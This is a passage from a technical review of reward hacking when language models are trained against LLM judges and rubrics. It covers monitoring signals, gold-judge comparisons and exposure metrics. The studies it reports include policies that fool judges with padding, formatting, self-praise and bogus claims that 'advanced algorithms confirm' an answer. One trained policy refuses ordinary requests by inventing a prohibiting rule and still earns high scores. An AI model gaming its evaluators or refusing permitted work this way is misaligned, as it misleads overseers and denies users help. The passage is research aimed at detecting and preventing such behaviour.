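Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel with medical and science experts on about 3,000 criteria per domain, using macro-F1, which averages performance on the passes and the fails. The panel's unanimous verdict scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 and 80.1, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. The panel therefore matched the experts hardly better than the strong judge it was checking. The two may share some mistakes, which would make the strong judge's exploitation rate look lower than it is. The experts also labeled responses from GPT-4 models, not from the trained policies, so this comparison does not show how well the panel grades responses shaped by a judge's reward.

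### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

The panel requires three expensive models at every checkpoint. As a cheaper signal, Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's system prompt, sample ten responses to each of the 300 prompts, and compute the average log-probability per token that the policy gives these responses with and without the rubric in view:

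$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\right]$$

If the average log-probability per token is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. Its negative, 0.3 here, estimates the per-token KL divergence between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it.

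In all four runs the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Two series that both rise for much of a run will correlate strongly, so the timing of the peaks is more informative. Under the weak judge, the gap peaked in mid-training, within 100 steps of the panel's score, while the training judge's score kept rising to the end or close to it. For the three policy sizes in medicine, stopping at the gap's peak would have given a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below when stopping at the training score's peak. The practical benefit was therefore small.

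The gap could also approach zero because the responses written with the rubric got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in the weak-judge runs and found that the panel's scores for those responses stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science, well above any score the policy achieved without the rubric. Increasing response length does not explain the signal either, because length grew most in the weak-judge runs, where the gap stalled.

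A stalled gap shows that the policy has stopped moving toward rubric-following responses, but not why. The cause could be exploitation, or the policy may just have reached its limit. The measure also uses the rubric as its target, so it cannot detect anything the rubric leaves out.

### Rubrics that reward worse answers

An incomplete rubric can mislead even a judge that applies it perfectly. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel to compare the final policy from the strong-judge medical run with the model before training. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7, were:

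| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The probable reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded responses for including things. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that a response meets by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. Training raised the share of presence criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more incorrect claims. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these correlations do not prove the mechanism.

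The judges in the comparison without a rubric were also not neutral. They were given a list of the qualities in the table and instructed to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions penalize long responses, so the size of the preference may depend on the prompt. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41. Human readers would have provided better evidence, but the fall in factual correctness is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste.

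Liu, Harrington and colleagues found a similar problem with length when they trained a different policy on GPT-OSS-120B's ratings. On HealthBench questions with a limit of 1,024 tokens, 97% of the trained policy's responses reached 4,000 characters, compared with 4% before training. The trained policy scored 0.208 under that limit, below the untrained model's 0.266. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, it scored higher than the untrained model, 0.322 to 0.257.

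### A gold judge, and what two diverging curves prove

One stronger judge costs less than a panel. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a separate "gold" judge. Every 20 steps, both judges graded responses to benchmarks outside the training data. The proxy-gold gap is the training judge's score minus the gold judge's, and the overclaim fraction is the share of all criteria that the training judge accepts and the gold judge rejects.

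A gold judge can replace the answer key in computing the judge-truth gap and its components. At step 600 of the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, the training judge accepted 87.7% of criteria and the gold judge accepted 48.7%, a gap of 39.0 points. Overclaims, which the training judge accepted and the gold judge rejected, made up 41.5% of all criteria, and the opposite error made up 2.5%. The training judge therefore accepted 81% of the criteria that the gold judge rejected, which is the figure comparable to a false-positive rate.

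In that run, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. In the science run, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak.

Yang and colleagues argue that this divergence shows reward hacking and not just bias in a judge, because a fixed bias shifts a judge's curve by a constant and so cannot make one curve fall while the other rises. This holds if the bias is a constant number of points, but judges rarely err in that way. If the judges instead have fixed error rates, with a Youden index of 0.3 for the training judge and 0.8 for the gold judge, a 10-point fall in quality lowers their scores by 3 and 8 points, and the gap widens by 5 points although neither judge has changed. But fixed error rates cannot send the curves in opposite directions as long as both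 judges are better than chance, so opposite directions are better evidence of reward hacking than a widening gap.

The argument fails if the bias depends on the kind of response. In the two invented cases below, the share of heavily formatted responses grows from 20% to 90%, and each judge treats formatting the same way throughout.

| Constant bias | True quality | Training judge | Gold judge |
|---|---|---|---|
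| Training judge adds 10 points for formatting | 50 → 45 | 52 → 54 | 50 → 45 |
| Gold judge deducts 20 points for formatting | 50 → 55 | 50 → 55 | 46 → 37 |

The curves diverge in both rows, so they are not enough to determine which judge is wrong. The policy exploits the training judge only in the top row. In the other row, the training judge is exactly right, the policy has improved, and the gold judge is wrong. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions would not hold if the bias varied with the responses.

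Their other evidence favors exploitation. Late responses from the ordinary runs consisted mostly of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and in science all of them hit the length limit. Such responses deserve low scores from a gold judge. Expert labels for some early and late responses would test this directly by showing whether the gold judge's error rates had changed.

The paper's remedy, Rubric Dropout, removes a random part of each rubric from the reward at every step, using the same reduced rubric for the whole group. A template that satisfies "well organized" then earns reward only at the steps that keep that criterion. Dropping about half the criteria raised the largest policy's average late gold score from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Overclaims fell from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science.

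The science result is large enough to take seriously, but the medical one may be noise. Almost every setting had a single training run. Yang and colleagues repeated this kind of dropout only for the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, where the two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for the run without dropout.

### Disagreement between two judges

When neither judge is clearly better, a trainer could watch how far apart their ratings are. Liu, Harrington and colleagues use this spread during training. They divide the difference between two judges' ratings by the length of the scale, so a difference of 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5 is a spread of 0.30. A response whose spread exceeds a threshold receives the average reward of the rest of its group, which makes its advantage zero. With this filter and a reward that gives more weight to the more confident judge, the policy scored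 0.364 on HealthBench, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. Without the filter, it scored 0.330.

They do not report how the spread changed over training, so the experiment provides little evidence about its value as an alarm. One of their findings suggests that the raw spread would work poorly for this purpose. Across four runs, the filter removed about a quarter of the 25,600 responses, and GPT-4o-mini had rated 99.6% of the removed responses higher than the other judge had. The spread thus mostly reflected one judge's leniency. A constant difference in leniency does not change GRPO's ranking, so it makes more sense to track how often the two judges rank the responses in a group differently.

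The benefit of the filter is uncertain too. In a test with another pair of judges, the score was 0.314 with no filter, 0.330 with a threshold that removed 5% of responses, and 0.273 with one that removed 2%. The four-point drop at 2% is more likely to come from differences between training runs than from removing so few responses.

Agreement between judges is even harder to interpret, because Zhou's judges from three model families often accepted the same wrong answers. Liu, Harrington and colleagues acknowledge that an ensemble keeps any bias its members share. They also warn that the filter may discard a response because one judge noticed a safety problem that the other missed.

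### Policies that also fool the gold judge

The main objection to every substitute that relies on another judge is that the policy may learn to fool that judge too. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed this happening in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which Mahmoud and colleagues used as their strong training judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the gold judge's scores from 0 to 9, then used those models as training judges for three policies.

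When the training judge gave a score without reasoning, most policies eventually received its maximum score while the gold judge's score fell. Larger training judges delayed this but did not prevent it.

Other training judges reasoned before scoring, having learned to do so from the gold judge's reasoning. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions, the gold score rose along with the training score, slowly at first and then quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps. Liu, Yu and colleagues read 100 responses from a trained Llama-3.1-8B policy and found that it consistently refused ordinary requests, made up a rule that prohibited them, and declared its refusal correct. The gold judge gave such responses high scores, even after several changes to its prompt that targeted the trick, so the usual comparison of the two curves would count the training as a success.

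The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark on which a judge compares each response with a baseline model's, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but another policy, trained on a judge that compared pairs of responses, learned similar tricks and scored 86.2% on them. Policies trained from the other two base models did not match the first policy's success on this benchmark.

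A gap between a training judge and a gold judge can therefore be evidence of exploitation, but a small gap is weak evidence that a run is sound. Here, training the judge on the gold judge's reasoning seems to have kept the gap small. Reasoning judges trained without it agreed with the gold judge's scores nearly as well (0.851 against 0.859 for the 4-billion-parameter version, where 1 is perfect agreement), but policies trained on them raised only the training judge's score. A model that helped train the judge is thus a poor choice for checking it, though GPT-4.1's failure shows that using a model that played no part in the training is not enough.

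An answer check would have exposed this trick if the policy had used it on a problem with a known answer, because a refusal contains no answer. This is a reason to include some checkable prompts in an otherwise open-ended run, though the policy might behave differently on them.

### Planted biases and reading the logs

None of these experiments can show exactly when exploitation began, because the true quality of the responses is unknown. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by deliberately adding a flaw to the reward. A clean judge scores each response against its rubric, and a separate judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if it finds a chosen feature. The reward is the sum of the two scores, but the log records them separately. The features were certain words, a blessing or similar tone, self-praise,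 and a fixed format.

They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, one of instructions and one of medical questions. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. They date the onset to the first step at which the average bonus passes about 0.1 (a fifth of responses have the feature) and the feature is also common among the highest-scoring responses. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds and took the most frequent result. Onset ranged from step 68 to step 478 and tended to come earlier when the feature already accompanied good responses. Self-praise was more common in poor responses at first, and its onset came after step 450 in both datasets.

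The damage also varied. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, and a policy trained on the clean reward scored 47.4. The policy that had learned self-praise fell to 36.1, but those that had learned the favored words or tone scored 44.4 and 43.2, slightly above the untrained model. Comparing those two policies only with the untrained model would have missed the exploitation.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether a language-model agent could find the onset of exploitation from an ordinary log, which contains the prompts, rubrics, responses and total rewards but not the separate parts of each reward. The agent compares early and late responses, proposes a feature that may be earning reward, counts it with code, and narrows down the step at which the feature spread. With Qwen3.5-plus, its estimates for the six exploited runs were off by a total of 120 steps, 82 of them in the format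 run, whose onset was gradual and hard to date. The same model in a general coding agent was off by 198 steps. A simpler monitor, which looked at three responses from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, raised no alarm in three of the six runs.

These figures measure how well the agent identifies when exploitation occurred in runs known to contain it, with the whole log available afterward. The planted features are also easy to count once someone suspects them. Zhou's policy left no such feature, so comparing the style of its early and late responses would probably not have exposed it.

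Planted biases may be most useful for testing other alarms. Before a long run, a trainer could run a short trial with a small bonus for a harmless feature and check whether the panel, the gold judge or the log-reading agent detects when the policy begins to exploit it. An alarm that misses the planted bonus is unlikely to catch a subtler flaw in the real judge.

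## Whether early error rates predict later exploitation

The earlier cases give little support for treating a low false-positive rate at the start of a long run as evidence that the policy won't exploit the judge later. Su's judge accepted under 1% of the model's wrong answers before training and 29% of them after. Zhang's weak test suites rewarded many wrong programs from the first step, and the problem did not grow. Experiments from 2026 suggest that early errors predict more when the trainer looks at which mistakes the judge accepts and how often the policy makes them.

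### How often a trick occurs and how often it works

A policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces the trick and the judge sometimes accepts it. Lyu and colleagues combine the two conditions in a measure called exposure, the expected number of rewarded responses per training step that use trick k:

$$x_k = N\,\pi_k f_k$$

$N$ is the number of responses per step (256 in their runs), $\pi_k$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that use trick $k$, and $f_k$ is the judge's false-positive rate on that trick. They measured $f_k$ by submitting a fixed text for each of 14 known tricks as the answer to 471 problems. They measured $\pi_k$ by sampling 4,000 responses from the starting policy, about 5% of what one training run generates.

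Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, used these tricks by itself in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so they fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by tricks. Each trick made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these percentages across three seeds so that every trick had each percentage once. This kept a trick's frequency independent of how readily a judge accepts it, so the experiment could separate the two factors.

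The main experiment had 36 GRPO runs of 300 steps each, across seven judges, and the judge supplied the whole reward. Exploitation of a trick was dated to the first of two consecutive evaluations at which the share of held-out outputs that fooled the judge with that trick was at least 5 percentage points above its step-0 level. Measuring from step 0 kept the judge's initial errors from counting as exploitation.

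Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first trick the policy adopted was the one with the highest exposure, which is false-positive rate multiplied by frequency. That trick had the highest false-positive rate in only six of the 12 runs and the highest frequency in two. In five runs, it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency.

One of six further runs, each seeded with just two tricks, shows how a less accepted trick can win. The first trick is to claim that the writer's advanced algorithms confirm the answer. The second is to claim that the answer follows from known theorems, without showing any work.

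| Trick | Share of the policy's responses | Judge accepts | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced algorithms | 2.13% | 61% | 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3 |
| Known theorems | 0.59% | 90% | 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4 |

The judge is easier to fool with the second trick, but the policy uses the first more than three times as often. The first trick took hold at step 60. Before training, Lyu and colleagues had predicted step 82, with a 90% window from step 44 to step 153. In two of the other runs, the theorem trick beat a slightly more common one that the judge accepted a third as often. The trick with the higher exposure won in all six runs. However, Lyu and colleagues trained only from starting policies in which one trick had at least twice the other's exposure, so the result does not show how well the method works when the two tricks have similar exposure.

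Most of the predictive value seems to come from splitting the false-positive rate by trick. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure separated exploited tricks from the others with an AUC of 0.974, and the per-trick false-positive rate alone reached 0.937. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers had an AUC of 0.379, worse than chance. This comparison puts accuracy at a disadvantage, because each judge has only one accuracy figure, which cannot rank the tricks within a run.

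Accuracy did not predict which of two judges studied by Huang and colleagues would be exploited more often. Their fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the model it came from (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted a lone brace as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. When Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against each judge on hard problems, the policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three seeds and the original in one.

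Exposure also predicts when a trick takes hold. In the main runs, doubling exposure roughly halved the number of steps before onset, and no trick with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. That cutoff probably depends on the length of the run. By the fitted curve, a trick with an exposure of 1 would take hold around step 280, and one with an exposure of 0.5 around step 570, well after the runs ended.

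### Hard prompts and later takeovers

Exploitation occurred only on hard prompts, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy prompts, which it had solved five to seven times, even a trick with an exposure of 9.4 did not become more common. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all responses on hard prompts and nearly two thirds on easy ones. A successful trick therefore gave an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard prompts but only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

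A trick becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the other responses in its group. A 61% acceptance rate is well above a group average of 21% but below an average of 64%. The hard and easy problems came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

The same comparison helps explain the one wrong prediction in four runs where Lyu and colleagues blocked a trick by rule. They predicted that a trick the judge accepted 30% of the time would win, but the judge already accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary responses, so the trick offered little advantage. An alternative score replaces $f_k$ with $(f_k - q)/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where q is the judge's average acceptance rate. This raised the AUC from 0.974 to 0.993, mostly by ranking tricks on easy prompts lower, but it also failed to predict the winner in that run.

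Exposure at the start predicts only which trick takes over first. In four of the six two-trick runs, the trick that the judge accepted less often took over first, but in three of these the other trick replaced it 10, 20 or 130 steps later. Once the first trick makes up most of a group's responses, the group's average reward approaches that trick's acceptance rate, so only a trick that the judge accepts more often can gain, provided the policy still produces it. In the worked example, the policy had stopped producing the theorem trick, so that trick never took over.

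Blocking the most exposed trick may therefore delay exploitation only briefly. In the two runs where Lyu and colleagues blocked the trick that originally took hold, another did so only 10 and 20 steps later than the first. A trainer who patches a judge needs its false-positive rate for every known trick, including those the policy rarely uses.

### How far seeded tricks resemble natural ones

The policy in these experiments had learned its tricks from fine-tuning data. About a quarter of the examples contained tricks in the main runs, and 3% to 3.8% did in the two-trick runs. None of the three control runs, which had no tricks in their fine-tuning data, showed exploitation. The evidence is limited to one small policy, one kind of mathematics problem and tricks that researchers already knew.

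Exploitation may begin differently when no trick is seeded. Without seeding, the total exposure of all 14 tricks was below 0.03, even assuming the judge accepted every one. Extending the fitted curve far beyond its data would put the onset near step 10,000, but Huang and colleagues' unseeded policy began exploiting its judge around step 450. That policy may have produced exploitative responses more often, larger batches may have given it more chances, or an early trick may have been a milder form of the one that eventually spread. A low measured exposure is only weak evidence that a long run will be safe, because a sample of 4,000 responses would probably miss a trick that occurs once in 10,000.

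### Ranking errors matter more than inflated scores

Exposure requires a list of tricks. The audit by Arunkumar and colleagues instead tests a scorer on texts of known quality, before there is a policy to sample. For each decision in the access-control task described earlier, a program finds every smallest set of facts that forces that decision. An explanation scores well if it cites the facts in one of these sets and few others.

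They degraded the exact scorer in seven ways, including replacing part of it with a language model, and trained Qwen3-4B against each version for 150 steps. In the audit, they recorded each scorer's selection error, which is the chance that it ranks the worse of two explanations higher, and its signed gap, which is its average score minus the exact scorer's average. A positive gap means the degraded scorer scores too high on average.

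| Scorer used for training | Selection error | Signed gap | True score after training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.871 | Improved |
| Do the cited facts force the decision? | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667 | Hacked |
| Are the relevant facts cited? | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 | Hacked |
| Is the decision named correctly? | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 | Starved |
| Exact, with 15% random errors on each fact | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678 | Diluted |
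| Exact, with one rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875 | Harmless |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 | Harmless |

Every run started from a true score of 0.731. The exact scorer's result averages two seeds, and the other rows show one seed each. These selection errors come from the rules used in training, so the figure for the scorer that checks only the decision differs from the 0.504 reported earlier for a fixed set of rules.

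The clearest case of hacking was padding. The scorer checked only whether the cited facts force the decision and never penalized irrelevant ones, so the policy learned to cite nearly everything. One late explanation cited eight facts, of which three mattered. On held-out cases, the flawed score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The explanations became slightly shorter as the number of cited facts rose, so a plot of response length would not have shown the problem.

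The scorer that checked only the decision soon gave every response full marks, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no learning signal. Arunkumar and colleagues call this starvation. Random errors diluted the signal, because the scorer often scored the worse explanation higher but consistently rewarded no particular behavior. The scorers in the harmless group gave scores that were too high or too low, but they mostly ranked the responses correctly.

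The language-model judge described earlier overrated the starting policy, so Arunkumar and colleagues informally expected reward hacking. Its low selection error correctly predicted that hacking would not occur. A trainer who looked only at the initial gap between judge scores and verified correctness would have rejected a usable judge, although this is a single run.

The sign of the gap is harder to interpret. Arunkumar and colleagues fitted the damage, meaning the loss of true score relative to the exact scorer, as

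$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

where s is the selection error and u is the share of steps that produced a learning signal. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic scorers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so optimism looks 2.3 times as harmful. But the padding scorer and the scorer with 15% random errors had similar selection errors, and their policies ended at almost the same true score. The difference in β appears because only 55% of the padding run's steps produced a signal, compared with all of the steps in the noisy run.

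The sign of a scorer's error affects what the trainer sees, and this alone makes an optimistic scorer more dangerous than a pessimistic one. The noisy scorer gave a score of about 0.52 at the end of training, which made the run look worse than it was. The padding scorer gave near-perfect scores while the policy got worse.

### What failed to replicate

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment in different software with eight new configurations, including a second model, Phi-3.5-mini. The padding scorer lowered the true score in all ten comparisons with an exact control, and by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The four outcomes recurred, and optimistic scorers again did more damage for a given s and u.

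The size of the damage did not replicate. It averaged 0.22 in the original experiment and ranged from 0.02 to 0.10 in the new ones. For the first new set, the original formula predicted a loss of 0.31 from the padding scorer and 0.39 from the scorer that checked only the decision. The actual losses were 0.08 and 0.03. In tests, neither the number of trained parameters, the numerical precision nor the length of training explained the difference.

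The audit gave similar results on 14 real access policies, but the task was too easy to provide much learning signal, and no scorer caused damage distinguishable from zero. The audit therefore seems useful for predicting the kind of failure but not its severity.

An early error rate does not account for the policy's ability, among other things. Phi-3.5-mini at first lost only 0.017 to the padding scorer, well within the error. After longer initial fine-tuning had made it better at the task, it lost 0.087, although the scorer had the same flaw both times. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that risk depends on the policy as well as the judge.

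### Random errors with the same average rate

A policy can't learn to exploit random errors, so a high rate of them can be less harmful than a low rate of errors that follow a pattern. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on short programming problems and deliberately reversed some test results. In their main experiment, they made a new random draw each time a problem came up and, with a fixed probability, reversed every result in the group.

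Without errors, the policy averaged 0.890 on the correct tests late in training. With up to 20% of groups reversed, its average stayed within 1 point of that. It was 2 points lower at 30% and 8 points lower at 40%. The intervals are wide, and the one at 20% includes a drop of nearly 3 points.

Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens to one group in five, the average update keeps its direction but shrinks to 60% of the clean one, because the reversed group cancels one of the four correct ones.

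Plesner and colleagues also compared four ways of arranging errors at the same 10% rate, so the false-positive rate, false-negative rate and Youden index (0.8) were identical. The best reward was 0.900 without errors. It fell slightly, to 0.891, when they reversed whole groups and to 0.893 when they reversed one test for a whole group. It fell further, to 0.864, when they reversed all the results of individual responses and to 0.854 when they reversed individual results. The last two arrangements can change which response in a group ranks highest. Three of the four results used only two seeds, but they are consistent with the finding that ranking errors matter more than errors in level.

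None of these errors depends on what the policy writes, so the experiment does not test whether a judge with persistent blind spots is safe. Two runs with model judges suggest caution. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's score kept rising. That looks like exploitation, although Plesner and colleagues did not identify a specific exploit. The smaller judge's approvals were also wrong more often, but the judges rated programs from different policies, which may explain some of the difference.

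The survey by Gupta and Joshi covers a wider set of studies and reaches a similar conclusion, that the structure of an error determines what kind of outcome to expect, and its rate mainly affects how severe that outcome is. Random errors mostly slow learning. Errors that a policy can learn to trigger can cause complete collapse even when the initial false-positive rate is very low, as Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) showed in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*.

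However, random errors can sometimes make training collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B still learned well with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. The Youden index at 30% is 0.4, so the errors should only have slowed learning.

Average accuracy still helps somewhat in choosing a judge. In one study that the survey cites, judges with at most 81% accuracy made the policy worse than before training, and judges with at least 92% improved it. Mahmoud and colleagues likewise saw less exploitation with the judge that had agreed more often with their panel before training. Both comparisons involved large differences between judges. Accuracy was little help in choosing among Lyu and colleagues' judges, which all scored above 93% on ordinary answers.

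### Breaking down the average

The overall false-positive rate on the policy's own responses is the sum of the exposures of every accepted mistake, divided by the number of wrong answers. It includes each mistake's exposure but doesn't separate one from another. Suppose 200 of 256 responses in a step are wrong and the judge accepts 40 of them, a false-positive rate of 20%. The 40 might all be unrelated slips, or 36 might be unrelated slips and four might be lone braces. The rate is the same in both cases, but in the second, one trick has an exposure of 4, which would correspond to an onset near step 70 on Lyu and colleagues' curve.

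Even an exposure of 2, about the lowest at which a trick took hold in the main runs, adds only one percentage point to this false-positive rate. By the formula given earlier, detecting a rise from 20% to 21% would take more than 25,000 wrong answers per period. Counting repeated mistakes is much easier, since that exposure corresponds to about 30 accepted copies of the same trick in a sample of 4,000 responses. Zhou's ceiling on the judge-truth gap cannot replace this count, because it shows how far the gap could grow but not whether it will.

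Later exploitation also depends on how many prompts there are for which the scorer accepts the same wrong answer. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested this with a tiny model that multiplies single digits. For each of 64 problems, the scorer accepted the correct answer and exactly one wrong one, so its false-positive rate was fixed. The researchers varied only how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer.

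Before training, 12.8% of the rewarded answers were wrong. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when each wrong answer earned reward on only one problem. When one wrong answer earned reward on all 64 problems, the share after training averaged 16.0%, and final accuracy was 84.0% instead of 97.4%. Across the ten runs with this universal answer, the share ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median of 11%, so an increase was not the typical result at that learning rate. At a higher learning rate, the share increased in every run.

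This happens because one set of parameters produces the answers to all the problems. If the scorer accepts the wrong answer on one problem, that answer becomes more likely on all of them, and rejecting it has the opposite effect. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the effect disappeared. This supports the earlier explanation that Zhang's faulty tests did little harm because each flaw could be exploited on only one task. The effect also matters when deciding which flaws to fix first. Two repairs that removed the same number of scorer errors led to final accuracies up to 38 points apart.

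The counts should also be separate for hard and easy prompts. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) used strong checks on only some of a policy's programs and found that starting with groups in which few responses had passed the weak check suppressed hacking with half the labels. The result comes from three seeds on one set of coding problems. Measurements from a policy that is not training can also mislead. In the same study, one auditing rule that looked better on fixed policies led to worse results when the policy trained with it.

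Besides the two error rates described earlier, Gupta and Joshi's reporting protocol includes the judge's exact configuration, tests with adversarial responses, an accurate reward alongside the training reward, several seeds, more than one model family, and results by problem and category. It omits how often the policy repeats each accepted mistake and on how many prompts the judge accepts that mistake. Both numbers come from the same log and would make the initial error rates more informative.

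Counting repeats can miss exploitation, as in Zhou's experiment, where the policy wrote convincing but wrong arithmetic with no feature to count. Selection error can be measured without such a feature, so the trainer can track it on the policy's own responses, along with a separate count of groups in which every accepted answer is wrong.

A single audit at the start is not enough, whichever measures the trainer chooses. In one of the two-trick runs, the trick that eventually dominated began with an exposure of only 0.89, well below the level at which any trick took hold in the main runs, but it reached onset by step 70.

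## What lowering the judge's weight does

Lowering $w_j$, the judge's weight in the reward mix, when the disagreement rises reduces the incentive to fool the judge on average. But GRPO compares responses within a group, and the size of the weight makes no difference in the groups where fooling the judge is rewarded most.

### The average effect

Suppose the judge answers yes or no, and its errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. A correct answer then earns $w_v + w_j(1 - m)$ on average, and a wrong one earns $w_j f$. If both are equally well formatted, the difference is

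$$D = w_v + w_j(1 - m - f) = w_v + w_j J$$

The judge contributes its weight times its Youden index. If it gives graded scores, it contributes its weight times the average score of correct answers minus the average score of wrong ones.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the judge's errors also affect. The table applies both steps to the earlier batch of 1,000 responses (60% accuracy, f = 0.3, m = 0.1, J = 0.6), treated as one group.

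| Weights of answer check and judge | D | Average advantage of correct answers over wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.88 | 1.98 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.84 |
| 0 and 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.27 |

Giving the judge half the weight reduces the advantage by only a tenth. Including the judge can never look beneficial in this calculation, which counts only correctness. Judges are usually included to assess the quality of the reasoning, which the calculation leaves out.

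With a lower judge weight, D also falls less if the judge gets worse. If J falls from 0.6 to 0.2, D drops from 0.80 to 0.60 at equal weights, but only from 0.96 to 0.92 when the judge's weight is 0.1. Since J cannot go below −1, D cannot become negative as long as the answer check's weight is at least as large as the judge's.

### Learning speed and the Youden index

Rad and colleagues worked out what J means for the speed of training when a single yes-or-no reward makes random errors. If p is the share of wrong answers to a prompt and η is the learning rate, their simplest model gives

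$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

The sign of J sets the direction of training, and its size affects only the speed. With J at 0.5, training should need roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect reward.

They tested the model by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight responses per prompt and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Unit tests decided which programs were correct, and the researchers flipped some of the verdicts at random. The starting model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. The results after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs, were:

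| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The predicted change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The claim about the final result is still open, because the runs stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisy runs were well behind. That claim also holds only without a drift penalty. With a penalty, according to the paper's analysis, training settles at a share of wrong answers that depends on J, so extra steps would not make up for a poor judge.

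In the two runs at J = 0.3, false positives harmed training more than false negatives did. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict the opposite, since a reward without false negatives should eventually remove wrong answers faster. Conditions at the start of training explain the result better. If every prompt began at 12.8% accuracy, then in groups of eight the average advantage of correct answers over wrong ones would be about 0.75 for the reward with only false negatives and 0.60 for the one with only false positives. On hard prompts, a trainer choosing between two thresholds with the same J should therefore prefer the stricter one.

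All of these errors were random, so no policy could learn to trigger them.

### Groups in which the weight cancels

Take a group of eight wrong answers, of which the judge accepts one. If all eight are well formatted, the accepted answer earns $w_j$ more than the others. The group's mean is $w_j/8$ above the common level and the standard deviation is $w_j\sqrt{7}/8$, so the accepted answer's advantage is

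$$\frac{w_j - w_j/8}{w_j\sqrt{7}/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$$

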